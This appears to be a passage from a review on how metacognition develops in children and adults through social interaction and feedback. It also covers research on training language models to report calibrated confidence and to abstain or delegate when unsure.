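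The stronger claim is that cultural selection shaped metacognition. For this to happen, people would have to differ in how they monitor themselves, pass on these differences through social learning, and pass on the better versions more often. Metacognition could then improve without anyone understanding why, much as natural selection improves an eye. Heyes and colleagues say this claim has less support, partly because nobody has seriously investigated it.

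Their main evidence for it is that cultures differ. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. But this is a difference in bias, and Heyes and colleagues knew of no comparable research on discrimination, which selection would have to improve. The difference in confidence is also not always in the same direction. In *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures*, Chinese undergraduates were more confident about a nonverbal problem-solving task than either Israeli undergraduates or a sample of the Western public, and they were also right more often.

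Heyes set out the broader theory behind the hypothesis in her book *Cognitive Gadgets*. She argues that language, imitation and mindreading evolved by cultural group selection, in which groups with better versions of a skill outcompete other groups. Morin objects in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?* that literacy, a recent and uncontroversial example of a culturally learned skill, did not spread that way, and asks why the others should have. His objection does not count against the weaker claim, because people can learn a skill from one another whether or not it spread through competition between groups.

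Twin studies offer another test. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so a rough estimate of heritability is

h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between twins in a pair. Heyes and colleagues noted that nobody had yet applied this method to metacognitive discrimination. Neuroscience News has since reported on a study by Xiaohong Wan and colleagues, who tested 57 identical and 48 fraternal pairs in Beijing and concluded that environment may matter more than genes for metacognition. The result favors the hypothesis, but the sample is small for the purpose. If both correlations were 0.4, the heritability estimate would be zero, with a 95% interval extending about 0.65 in either direction. The researchers acknowledged modest effect sizes and statistical power, according to PsyPost, in *Metacognitive abilities may be more influenced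 by environment than genetics*. "Environment" in a twin study also covers everything that isn't genetic, including illness, solitary practice and, in the simplest models, errors of measurement.

### Infants who ask for help

If children learned all their self-monitoring from other people, infants should have little of it and animals should have none. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested 80 infants aged 20 months with a method adapted from research on rhesus monkeys. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes, sometimes behind a curtain so that the infant couldn't see which. After a delay of 3 to 12 seconds, the infant pointed to a box. Half the infants had first learned that they could turn to their parent for help instead of pointing.

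Infants with this option pointed to the right box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The difference remained in trials where the infant had seen the toy hidden (69% against 57%). Infants who regularly used the option asked more often after longer delays and when they had not seen where the toy went. Fourteen of the 40 infants who had the option never used it, and they did no better than those without it.

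The infants might have tried harder with a helpful parent nearby. Goupil and colleagues reply that greater effort should have produced more right answers, but the infants only made fewer errors. However, an infant who asked for help only when she would otherwise have guessed between two boxes should have given up as many correct guesses as wrong ones. Since the rate of right answers hardly differed between the groups, something besides self-monitoring, perhaps effort or chance, may have contributed. The effect of the delay is better evidence of self-monitoring, because general enthusiasm would not make infants ask for help mainly when they were likely to have forgotten.

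Infants who had not learned that they could ask for help also looked to their parents sometimes, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones. They needed to be shown that asking would work. The training was short, and help-seeking did not increase during the test, so the training probably taught infants to use a signal of uncertainty they already had. Infants may look to others for information even earlier. *I don't know but I know who to ask* (Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise, 2020) reports that 12-month-olds actively seek it from knowledgeable adults.

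A 20-month-old has already interacted a lot with other people, so these experiments cannot exclude social learning. Experiments with animals come closer to doing so. Monkeys decline difficult trials in similar tasks, and rats and even bees put off a decision or seek more information when they don't have enough. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) gave children a test designed for animals, in which they had to say whether a color was more pink or more blue. The children asked for help most often on the hardest colors, those nearest the midpoint.

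Heyes and colleagues do not dispute these findings. They think simple learning from reward may explain what animals do, but concede that rodents and monkeys may also have a separate process for evaluating their own decisions. Inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex can change how well these animals judge their performance without changing the performance itself. But such a process could be automatic, and the hypothesis concerns only what a person can consciously reflect on and report.

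Goupil and colleagues, on the other hand, consider the infants' requests an early form of explicit metacognition because the infants communicated their uncertainty. Under Heyes and colleagues' definition, the monitoring must also depend on working memory. One could test whether it does by checking if distracting infants makes their requests for help less selective, though it would be hard to distract them without also making them forget where the toy is.

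### "Do you know which animal it is?"

Young children are bad at saying that they do not know something when they know part of the answer. They do well when they know nothing about what is in a box. But if they see two toys and then learn that one of them is in the box, a situation psychologists call partial ignorance, many claim to know which toy it is, and some still do so at age 6.

Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children’s Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, asked whether children do better when someone needs the information. An experimenter told 36 German children aged 3 and 4 that an adult called Max wanted to know what was in a box. The children could tell him themselves or leave it to the experimenter. They agreed to tell Max on 63% of trials when they knew which toy was inside, 47% when they knew it was one of two, and 33% when they had seen no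 toy beforehand. Later the experimenter asked the same children directly whether they knew what was in the box, and when it was one of two toys, they again claimed to know too often.

The children seem to have been more cautious with Max than in describing their own knowledge, but the comparison is uneven. They declined to inform him on 37% of trials even when they knew the answer, perhaps because they were shy or happy to let the experimenter do it. Kim and colleagues nevertheless scored every refusal under partial ignorance as correct. The children informed Max only 16 percentage points less often under partial ignorance than under full knowledge. They also always did the task with Max first, so task order could have affected the difference.

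Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) went further in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* by having the partner ask for an explicit report. In four studies with 195 children, an experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a three-sided box and left. The child's partner, another adult, would win a sticker if she named the animal correctly, and she always followed any advice the child gave. On some trials the child sat at a clear window, and on others at a blurry one that did not reveal which animal it was.

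In the first study, 3- and 5-year-olds expressed uncertainty far more often at the blurry window than at the clear one, but the researchers counted shrugs, hesitant guesses and attempts to peek as uncertainty. In the next study, the partner asked, "Do you know which animal it is?", and the researchers counted only explicit denials. The 3-year-olds admitted their ignorance on 81% of trials and the 5-year-olds on 61%, which is odd if the ability improves steadily with age.

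A blurry window might itself remind a child that she cannot see, so the third study replaced it with an opaque side. The fourth also removed the partner, and the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question instead. Both studies tested only 3-year-olds. The table shows how often children of this age said they did not know.

| Who asked | What the partly ignorant child faced | Said so when partly ignorant | Said so when they knew |
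|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Blurry window | 81% | 2% |
| Partner | Opaque side | 63% | 3% |
| Experimenter | Opaque side | 45% | 5% |

The low figures in the last column show that the children weren't just saying "no" to everything. Repeated questioning also doesn't explain most of their correct admissions with a partner, since about 90% of those came in reply to the first question.

The comparison between 63% and 45% bears most directly on social context, since only the partner differed. Meyer and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the social and non-social versions (p = 0.11). If every child had given the same answer on both trials, the 95% interval for the 18-point gap would run from about −6 to 41 points. An 18-point social effect may well exist, but detecting it reliably with one answer per child would take about 120 children in each group, and these studies had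 32 and 33. The researchers also tested the groups in separate studies instead of assigning children at random, and the children without a partner were on average over a month younger.

In earlier non-social studies, children had admitted partial ignorance on only 22% and 30% of trials. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the rise to 81% is probably more than non-social changes could explain. But their own non-social version reached 45%, so a good part of the rise did not require a partner. They suggest the three-sided box helped by making the contrast between knowing and not knowing easy to see. The number of toys may also have helped, since a 3-year-old may find it easier to notice that she does not know when there are more ways to be wrong. Children usually chose between two toys in the earlier procedure, so a guess was right half the time, but with three animals it was right only a third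 of the time.

### Revealing an ability and creating one

Frith thinks explicit metacognition serves mainly, and perhaps only, to improve social interaction. He speculates that its content begins as a blank slate, which people fill through discussions, stories and pictures. Meyer and colleagues place their results in the same tradition, which goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He held that children first use higher abilities with other people and later internalize them for use alone.

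If a larger study confirmed that 3-year-olds admit ignorance more readily to a partner, it would show that a partner helps reveal what children know about themselves, but not that dealing with partners gave them that knowledge. Similarly, a quiet room can improve a child's score on a mathematics test without teaching her mathematics. The children in these studies took part in single sessions without any training in metacognition, so their ability to recognize their ignorance was largely in place when they arrived. They might have acquired it from three years of conversation, from opening boxes on their own, or simply from growing older.

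A partner could make children admit ignorance more often without affecting their self-monitoring. For a child choosing among three animals, as on an exam, guessing is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than half the reward for a right one. There is no penalty when the adult asking already knows the answer, but a wrong guess may lose a partner her sticker. A child who cares about the partner might say "lion" to the adult who knows the answer and "I don't know" to the partner, while being equally aware of her ignorance both times. Meyer and colleagues had also taught the children before the task that it was acceptable to admit ignorance, which would make admitting it easier.

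The same distinction applies to a language model. Telling it that a colleague will rely on its answer may make it abstain more often, but a prompt does not change its parameters. Only training could give it a better sense of its limits that persists when the prompt no longer mentions a colleague.

To find out whether interaction creates the ability in children, researchers would need to train them and then test them alone. *Repeated Feedback Can Benefit Seven-Year-old’s Uncertainty Monitoring in a Memory Task* provides a precedent for this method. The study randomly assigned classrooms to feedback on the children's self-monitoring, feedback on their performance, or a control activity, over six computerized sessions. Only feedback on self-monitoring improved how well the children tracked their uncertainty, and this benefit was small and appeared in one statistical analysis but not another.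 Their memory did not improve. The training was again direct supervision, since the feedback concerned the children's own monitoring.

A study of social learning would leave that feedback out. It could take 3-year-olds who claim to know what is in the box when they do not, and randomly divide them into three groups. Over several weeks, one group would play hiding games with an adult who sincerely asked for their advice, acted on it, and talked about her own confidence, sounding sure when she was likely to be right and doubtful when she was not. A second group would play with an adult who used the same words equally often but at random. The third would play alone with the same boxes and find out what was in them just as often. Some weeks later, all the children would work alone on a different task, such as identifying blurred pictures. The researchers would then compare the groups' discrimination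 at equal accuracy.

If having a partner only reveals an ability children already have, both groups with a partner should admit more ignorance from the first session and lose that advantage when they work alone. If practice at advising creates the ability, both groups should improve over the weeks and stay better when they work alone. If children learn it from what others know, as Heyes and colleagues believe, those whose partner's confidence was well founded should do best.

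Testing the stronger claim would require another generation of learners. Heyes and colleagues suggest giving people metacognitive training on a perceptual task, then having them collaborate with untrained people on a memory task. If the untrained partners' confidence then differed more between their right and wrong answers, the skill would have passed from one person to another. They also predict that people with better metacognition will be better at teaching it, which would make the more useful versions more likely to spread.

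## Do people who teach or advise others learn their own limits?

Some researchers have run training experiments similar to the one that would be needed with children, but using arithmetic and biology instead of hiding games. Pupils taught a computer character or checked its work, and most later took a test without it.

The idea behind these experiments is that checking your own work requires solving and checking at the same time. If someone else solves the problem, you can give more attention to checking. Gelman and Meck found in 1983 that preschoolers could spot a puppet's counting mistakes even on counts beyond their own ability. Teaching may also motivate people to check, because a pupil who would ignore her own error can feel responsible for her student's. In *Interactive Metacognition*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues suggest that learners who practice monitoring someone else's thinking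 will eventually monitor their own. They say they do not test the strong version of this claim, in which monitoring others comes before monitoring oneself.

### Catching a dinosaur's mistakes

Okita (2013), in *Learning from the folly of others*, tested whether looking for someone else's mistakes leads pupils to check their own work. She randomly assigned 40 pupils aged 9 to 11, from a public school in Harlem, to two versions of a 45-minute lesson on a multiplication shortcut. One group solved ten problems alone. The other solved five and watched ProJo, a cartoon dinosaur introduced as a pupil one grade below them, work through five more. Pupils in the second group pressed a stop button when they thought ProJo had made a mistake.

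ProJo solved two of its problems correctly and made a mistake in each of the other three. One mistake was a common one, and the other two were copies of errors the pupil had made on a test the day before, though nobody told her this. Pupils never stopped ProJo when it was right. They caught the common mistake 85% of the time, but caught their own errors only 43% of the time.

A pupil who believes in a wrong procedure will presumably approve when others use it, so judging others may not correct her blind spots. However, the replayed errors mostly involved losing track of a step or mixing up the procedure, and Okita points out that these may be harder to follow than a wrong multiplication fact. Showing each pupil's errors to a classmate as well would separate the two explanations. If the classmate caught errors that the pupil missed, the blind spot would be personal. This matters for language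 models because copies of one model are likely to share their blind spots.

Okita also concludes that pupils found it easier to catch ProJo's mistakes than their own, but the figures do not quite support this. Pupils judged ProJo's work correctly 74% of the time, while pupils working alone solved 58% of the same problems. The study did not record how often the pupils working alone noticed that they had got a problem wrong.

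Pupils in both groups then took a test alone. Scores rose from 50% to 65% among those who had monitored ProJo and from 51% to 53% among the rest, but neither the larger gain nor the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

Okita therefore ran a longer experiment with 22 pupils, again assigned at random, who trained for an hour on each of two days. The software logged each time a pupil changed one of her own answers. Pupils who took turns with ProJo made an average of 32.6 changes, of which 18.8 (about 58%) were correct. Those who worked alone made 9.6, of which 8.6 (90%) were correct. People correct obvious slips first, so pupils who just became quicker to doubt their answers would show the same pattern. The log is therefore good evidence that pupils who worked with ProJo checked their answers more, but only weak evidence that they had a better sense of which ones to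 check.

On a paper test the next day, without ProJo, the pupils who had monitored it got 96% of the calculations right, and those who had trained alone got 55%. This is the most encouraging evidence in these experiments that the benefit carries over to working alone. But the sample was very small, and part of the gap arose because the pupils who trained alone did worse on the test than at the end of training, when they got 68% right. They may have been bored after doing fourteen puzzles alone. The test also measured arithmetic, not self-monitoring, and the pupils who monitored ProJo may have learned some of the arithmetic by watching it solve most of each puzzle correctly.

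### Working harder for a pupil than for oneself

Betty's Brain, which Leelawong and Biswas described in 2008, gives the learner a more demanding role. The pupil teaches an animated character by drawing a map of causes and effects, and the character answers questions by following the arrows. If the map says that more blood flow to the skin increases heat release, and that more heat release decreases body temperature, Betty concludes that more blood flow lowers body temperature. In the simplest case she multiplies the signs along the path:

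(+1) × (−1) = −1

Betty always reasons logically, so her wrong answers come from the map. When Schwartz and colleagues tested 30 sixth-graders, the characters' scores correlated with the pupils' scores on paper tests. A pupil who finds a gap in Betty's knowledge may well have found a gap in her own, which would not be true if she were checking a stranger's knowledge.

Chase, Chin and colleagues (2009), in *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect*, tested whether the belief alone that one is teaching makes a difference. Sixty-two eighth-graders used the same software to learn how fevers work. Some believed the on-screen character was their student, and the others believed it represented themselves. The researchers assigned half-classes, not individual pupils, to the two conditions and balanced the groups on earlier science marks.

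On the first day, when only this belief differed, the teachers spent nearly twice as long reading about fevers. Over two days they also edited their maps more often (12.7 times a day against 8.1) and submitted them to more quizzes. Chase and colleagues call this extra effort on a student's behalf the protégé effect. When everyone took a paper test on the third day, the teachers did better on the harder questions, and the benefit was clearest among pupils with low marks.

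The effect is on effort and subject knowledge. Testing whether it extended to self-monitoring would have required asking the pupils how sure they were of their own test answers. Wagers in a quiz game were a promising measure, since pupils bet up to 500 points on each answer and a bet roughly indicates confidence. But the researchers analyzed effort, learning and, in a second study, what the pupils said, not how well the wagers tracked right answers.

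The second study comes closer to measuring self-knowledge. Chase and colleagues asked 24 fifth-graders to think aloud as they played, either through a character they had taught or as themselves. After a wrong answer, the teachers made an average of 1.67 remarks about who was responsible, compared with 0.65 for the others. Every teacher chose to revise before the next round, compared with 64% of the others. The teachers may not have been more willing to admit error, though, because they blamed themselves alone no more often than the others did (0.54 remarks per wrong answer, against 0.65). Their additional remarks blamed the character, or the character and the child together, as in "I guess I didn't teach him that".

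Chase and colleagues suggest that having a student to teach protects a pupil's ego, which makes failure easier to face. If so, the benefit might disappear when the pupil works alone, with nobody to share the blame. Facing failure also did not improve learning in their study, since the two groups' scores on a later test did not differ significantly. *Teaching without learning*, an experiment at Lund University with 94 Swedish pupils, also found no correlation between the strength of the protégé effect and scores on a knowledge test.

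### Seven weeks later

If teaching improves self-monitoring, students who have taught should be better at learning a new subject afterwards. In *Incorporating Self Regulated Learning Techniques into Learning by Teaching Environments*, Biswas, Leelawong and colleagues (2004) divided 45 fifth-graders into three groups matched on test scores. The first group drew maps of a river ecosystem with help from a computer coach. The second taught Betty, a computer character. The third also taught Betty, but she refused to take a quiz until the student had checked her reasoning, and a mentor character called Mr. Davis offered advice on how to study.

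About seven weeks later, all three groups studied the nitrogen cycle with the same plain mapping program, without Betty or the advice. The pupils who had taught the demanding Betty included an average of 1.1 correct causal links in their maps, compared with 0.1 for those who had taught the ordinary Betty and 0.2 for those with a coach. Teaching therefore gave a lasting advantage only when combined with explicit instruction in checking, and even then the advantage was about one link per pupil.

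Schwartz and colleagues report a more favorable result for teaching. They compared similar versions of the software among 51 fifth-graders and tested the pupils on the nitrogen cycle six weeks later. Both groups that had taught Betty drew better maps than the group with a coach. But in this follow-up everyone had to teach a basic Betty, which the coached pupils had never done, so experience with the task could explain some of the difference. The extra prompts no longer significantly affected the maps.

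The prompts did affect how pupils worked. Asking Betty to explain her answer step by step is a good way to find an error in a long chain of causes. In the follow-up, pupils who had received the prompts did this about twice as often as pupils who had only taught Betty, who did it about twice as often as the coached group. None of the groups did it much, and the way the researchers had pooled the data ruled out a significance test. In a separate study by the same researchers, similar prompts helped when they were about Betty's learning but not when they were about the pupil's own. Pupils may be more willing to take advice about checking work when the work is someone else's.

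These advantages proved hard to reproduce in ordinary classrooms, where researchers could not help each pupil. *From Design to Implementation to Practice a Learning by Teaching System* (Biswas, Segedy and Bunchongchit, 2015), a review of ten years' work, describes a study in which 18 of 40 pupils made very little progress in teaching Betty. In another, pupils ignored 77% of the feedback from Betty and Mr. Davis. Many could not identify a causal relationship in a paragraph of text, and a quiz result is little help to a pupil who cannot tell which link might be wrong. A summary by the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, adds that pupils in one pilot study used promising strategies less as time went on, which suggests the benefits may not last.

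### Forecasters in teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports a much larger comparison, which involved adults and measured confidence directly. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams, and to receive a short training in probability or none. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Team members discussed their reasons but made their own forecasts.

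Training and teamwork each lowered Brier scores and improved both calibration and resolution, the score's measure of discrimination. Tetlock, who helped lead the project, and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% across four years of tournaments.

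The teams improved more than the trained individuals, but this could be because they were still sharing information when the researchers scored them. A forecaster whose teammate has read the local newspapers knows more about the election, which improves her resolution whether or not she knows her own limits any better. To test whether the gain carried over to solo work, the researchers would have had to break up the teams and give the members new questions to answer alone. The trained individuals had no teammates, so their smaller gain is better evidence of a skill they could use by themselves.

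Here too, the forecasters had direct supervision, because they all learned their Brier scores, which compare their confidence with what happened. Mellers and colleagues therefore measured what teamwork adds to direct supervision. They did not measure how much people would learn from teammates without those scores, which is the more important question for social supervision.

### Practice with one's own confidence

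Teaching people directly might work better when the lesson is about confidence itself. The cultural origins hypothesis relies on an experiment of this kind, reported in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2019). Over eight sessions, 61 adults made difficult visual judgments and rated their confidence. Of these, 29 received feedback on their confidence ratings, and the other 32 received feedback only on their visual judgments.

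Feedback on confidence improved people's Brier scores in both the visual task and a memory task. Part of the improvement was a general shift in how confident they said they were. But their meta-d′/d′ ratio also rose, which suggests they also got better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones. Everyone worked alone throughout, so there was no question of whether the improvement would carry over to working alone.

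In *Metacognitive Improvement* (2022), Rouy and colleagues doubted Carpenter and colleagues' result. The first session had offered no reward, so people may have put more care into their ratings once they were paid for them. The reward scheme also did not match the instructions about what the points on the confidence scale meant, so participants might have improved by working out how the researchers wanted them to use the scale. When Rouy and colleagues corrected both problems and repeated the training, they found moderate evidence that it did *not* improve metacognition.

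This weakens the evidence that adults learn their limits through direct supervision. It does not strengthen the case for learning through social interaction. Conversation gives people plenty of practice in learning what a scale means, so a measure that improves with such practice would mislead researchers there too.

### When partners mislead each other

In the striped-patch experiments that Frith describes, partners gained from a shared language of confidence. But Bang and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Matching in Group Decision-Making*, found that people deciding together tend to roughly match how often they express certainty and doubt. This works well if they are equally good at the task, but otherwise the weaker partner sounds too sure, the stronger one not sure enough, or both.

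Suppose Anna is right 80% of the time and Ben 60% on questions with two possible answers, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44% of questions:

P(disagree) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44

Anna is right in 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, of those disagreements. If the two sound equally confident and settle disagreements by tossing a coin, they will be right on 48% + 22% = 70% of all questions, compared with the 80% Anna would get right by ignoring Ben.

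Matching need not make either of them worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If Ben raises all his ratings by the same amount, his calibration gets worse but his AUROC stays the same. He might then keep giving inflated ratings when he works alone. Bang and colleagues found that matching is a fairly robust strategy when people do not know who is the better judge, which may be why people adopt it. Copies of one language model are about equally accurate, so matching would do less harm among them than in a team of strong and weak models.

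People who have learned a lot about others may not apply it to themselves. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked students before a charity flower sale whether they would buy a daffodil and what share of their peers would. Of the students, 83% said they would buy one, and on average they expected 56% of their peers to do so. After the sale, 43% reported having bought one. Further experiments suggested that this was partly because people used information about how others typically behave to predict another person's behavior, but not to predict their own.

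People flatter themselves when they predict that they will buy a flower for charity, and they may be less vain about whether they know a fact, such as the capital of Mongolia. Still, the result counts against the assumption that people who learn about others' failings automatically learn about their own. A pupil could become an expert on the mistakes fifth-graders make and still regard herself as an exception. Training in judging others would need some step that makes her compare her own case with theirs.

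Epley and Dunning's later paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), was more favorable to self-knowledge. It separated bias from discrimination, which is how well predictions distinguish the people who will act from those who won't. People were again too optimistic about themselves, while their peers were nearly unbiased about them. But people's predictions about themselves tracked who would actually do the good deed better than their peers' predictions did, so they had some knowledge that their peers lacked. A person could use other people's record to judge how far to lower her overall confidence, but not to judge which of her own answers to doubt.

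## How far does direct supervision take language models?

Feedback on confidence has produced large gains in language models, compared with small and disputed gains in people. This is partly because a model can be trained on 20,000 questions, far more than a person would sit through. Teaching models through interaction would have to match these gains or succeed where direct supervision fails.

### Learning to refuse

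Kadavath and colleagues showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models can predict their own accuracy to some extent. As Yang and colleagues explain, the paper separates two judgments. A model can estimate the chance that an answer it has written is true or, before writing one, the chance that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor for the second judgment and tested it on tasks it had not been trained on.

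Refusal tuning trains the reply itself. In R-Tuning, a version from 2024, researchers first have a model answer a set of questions. Where it was right, they keep the correct answer as the training target, and where it was wrong, they make the target "I don't know". They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on these targets. (The model that Eisenstein and colleagues trained alone on labeled hedges, for comparison with their team, belongs to the same family.)

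An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used R-Tuning to train Llama-3-8B on general-knowledge questions, then compared it with the original model, which was simply asked to abstain when unsure. They gave each model one score out of 100 for answering the questions the original model had got right and another for declining those it had got wrong. On new general-knowledge questions, R-Tuning doubled the score for declining, from 35.3 to 71.6, and hardly changed the score for answering. On real search queries, a kind of question the model had not been trained on, the score for declining rose from 56.3 to 78.1, but the score for answering fell from 61.4 to 47.0, presumably because the model now declined many questions it could have answered.

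An and colleagues blame part of this over-abstention on bad labels. A question can be labeled known because of a lucky guess, or unknown because a correct answer was badly formatted. If the model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, a single attempt is equally likely to produce either label. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and kept only the quarter of the questions that it sorted most clearly. This raised the score for answering search queries to 54.0 without making the model worse at declining, though the score is still well short of 61.4.

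### Rewarding honest confidence

Refusal tuning also sorts every question into one of two groups, but a user may want to know whether the chance of a right answer is 60% or 95%. The usual training of reasoning models doesn't encourage such distinctions either. It gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it encourages guessing, as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

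Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from its reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected penalty is the same as the expected Brier score, which rearranges to

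(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model controls only the first term, so it does best to state q = p. If the true chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.40 for stating 100%, and 0.33 for stating 30%.

With the Brier penalty, a model that states its confidence honestly earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence avoids the penalty but earns 0. Some other penalties that encourage honesty lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the deliberate error would earn more. Damani and colleagues show that the penalty has to be bounded to prevent this, as the Brier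 penalty is.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table shows how well stated confidence tracked accuracy on HotpotQA and, on average, on six other tests ranging from trivia to graduate-level science. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so lower is better.

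| Method | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, separate confidence classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Same model, probability of its answer's words | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

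The model trained with the ordinary reward answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed complete certainty every time. Its AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, is consistent with that. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy (62.1%).

RLCR's improvement in discrimination was less impressive. On HotpotQA, the probability that the ordinary model assigned to the words of its own answer separated right from wrong slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, even without training for that purpose. So RLCR partly taught the model how to report, on a sensible scale, information it already had. The model could also earn much of its reward on HotpotQA by noticing that a paragraph was missing, which any reader can do, without learning anything particular to itself. On the other tests, which are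 more informative, RLCR had the best discrimination of any method, but its calibration error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA.

### What trained confidence follows

A model's confidence could improve because it has learned where it tends to go wrong, or because it has learned to report how strongly it favors an answer. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found a way to distinguish these two possibilities. They trained ten fairly small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers could read the exact probability a model gave each option, and they defined its accuracy on a question as the probability it gave the correct one. They also held out whole topics for testing, so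 a model could train on most branches of medicine and then be tested on ophthalmology.

Before training, the correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04. After training it was 0.73, and it rose for every model on every dataset. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first comes from asking the model for a number and the second from a probe, a simple formula that computes a confidence from the model's internal activity. Some of the improvement may therefore come from measuring confidence better rather than from changes to the models. Training a probe on the unchanged models would test this.

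Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favors one option, whether or not it is the right one:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities across the M options. Consistency is 0 when the model finds all options equally likely and 1 when it gives one option all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the rest. Its consistency is 0.88, so confidence that follows consistency will be high whether the favored option is right, which makes its accuracy 0.97, or wrong, which makes it 0.01.

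After Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though it reliably chose the same wrong option on many questions and so had an accuracy near zero on them. The pattern was reversed in arithmetic, where confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

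Confidence could have followed accuracy in arithmetic because of something about the subject, or only because the test problems closely resembled the training problems. To find out, Yax and colleagues tested every model on every subject. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy in arithmetic but consistency in science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, it followed consistency even in arithmetic. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

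Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model reads it from its own state, and accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, because the model has in effect learned its own record on certain topics, as an observer might. Consistency carries over to new subjects but misses confident errors, while accuracy tracking catches those errors, but only on questions like the ones the model trained on. Consistency is still useful, as the correlation of 0.81 shows, because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right.

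### Which tasks, and which attempts?

The weights that Yax and colleagues added to each model could only be used to predict accuracy, and the model couldn't answer questions while they were switched on. Yang and colleagues wanted a single model that would choose "self-solve" or "delegate" and then solve the questions it kept. They scored the choices with macro-F1, which averages how well a model picks out the questions it can solve and how well it picks out those it can't. For Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning raised this score from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. On average across all their models, reinforcement learning did not reduce problem-solving ability, whereas training on labels alone did.

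The mathematics labels were lenient because a question counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. A question that a model gets right one time in five would be labelled solvable 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so the model could be rewarded for taking on questions it usually gets wrong.

The skill transferred unevenly between subjects. Models trained on science judged mathematics questions almost as well as models trained on mathematics, with scores of 0.78 and 0.79. But Qwen3-4B scored only 0.51 on science questions when trained on mathematics, compared with 0.64 when trained on science. The researchers also tested the models on 722 programming problems, a subject neither kind of training had covered. The original models attempted every problem, which gave them scores of 0.36 and 0.41. The best trained versions scored 0.64 and 0.63.

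Part of this skill is recognizing hard questions. When Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions among mathematics questions from the same benchmark, the scores fell by only 3 to 10 points, so much, but not all, of the performance came from telling grade-school problems from competition problems. On the programming problems, the models' decisions correlated with their own success rates even after the researchers controlled for how often a different model, OLMoE, solved each problem (partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32). This suggests some self-knowledge but doesn't prove it, because one comparison model can't capture everything that makes a problem hard for most models.

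In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on text-based simulations of household chores. At every step, the agent stated the chance that its attempt would eventually succeed, and it received a Brier reward based on how close that estimate was to the outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

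As Hathidara points out, most of that improvement can be explained by the agent's lower average confidence, which fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have had no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so by this measure the best of them were only slightly better than an agent that always stated 5.7%.

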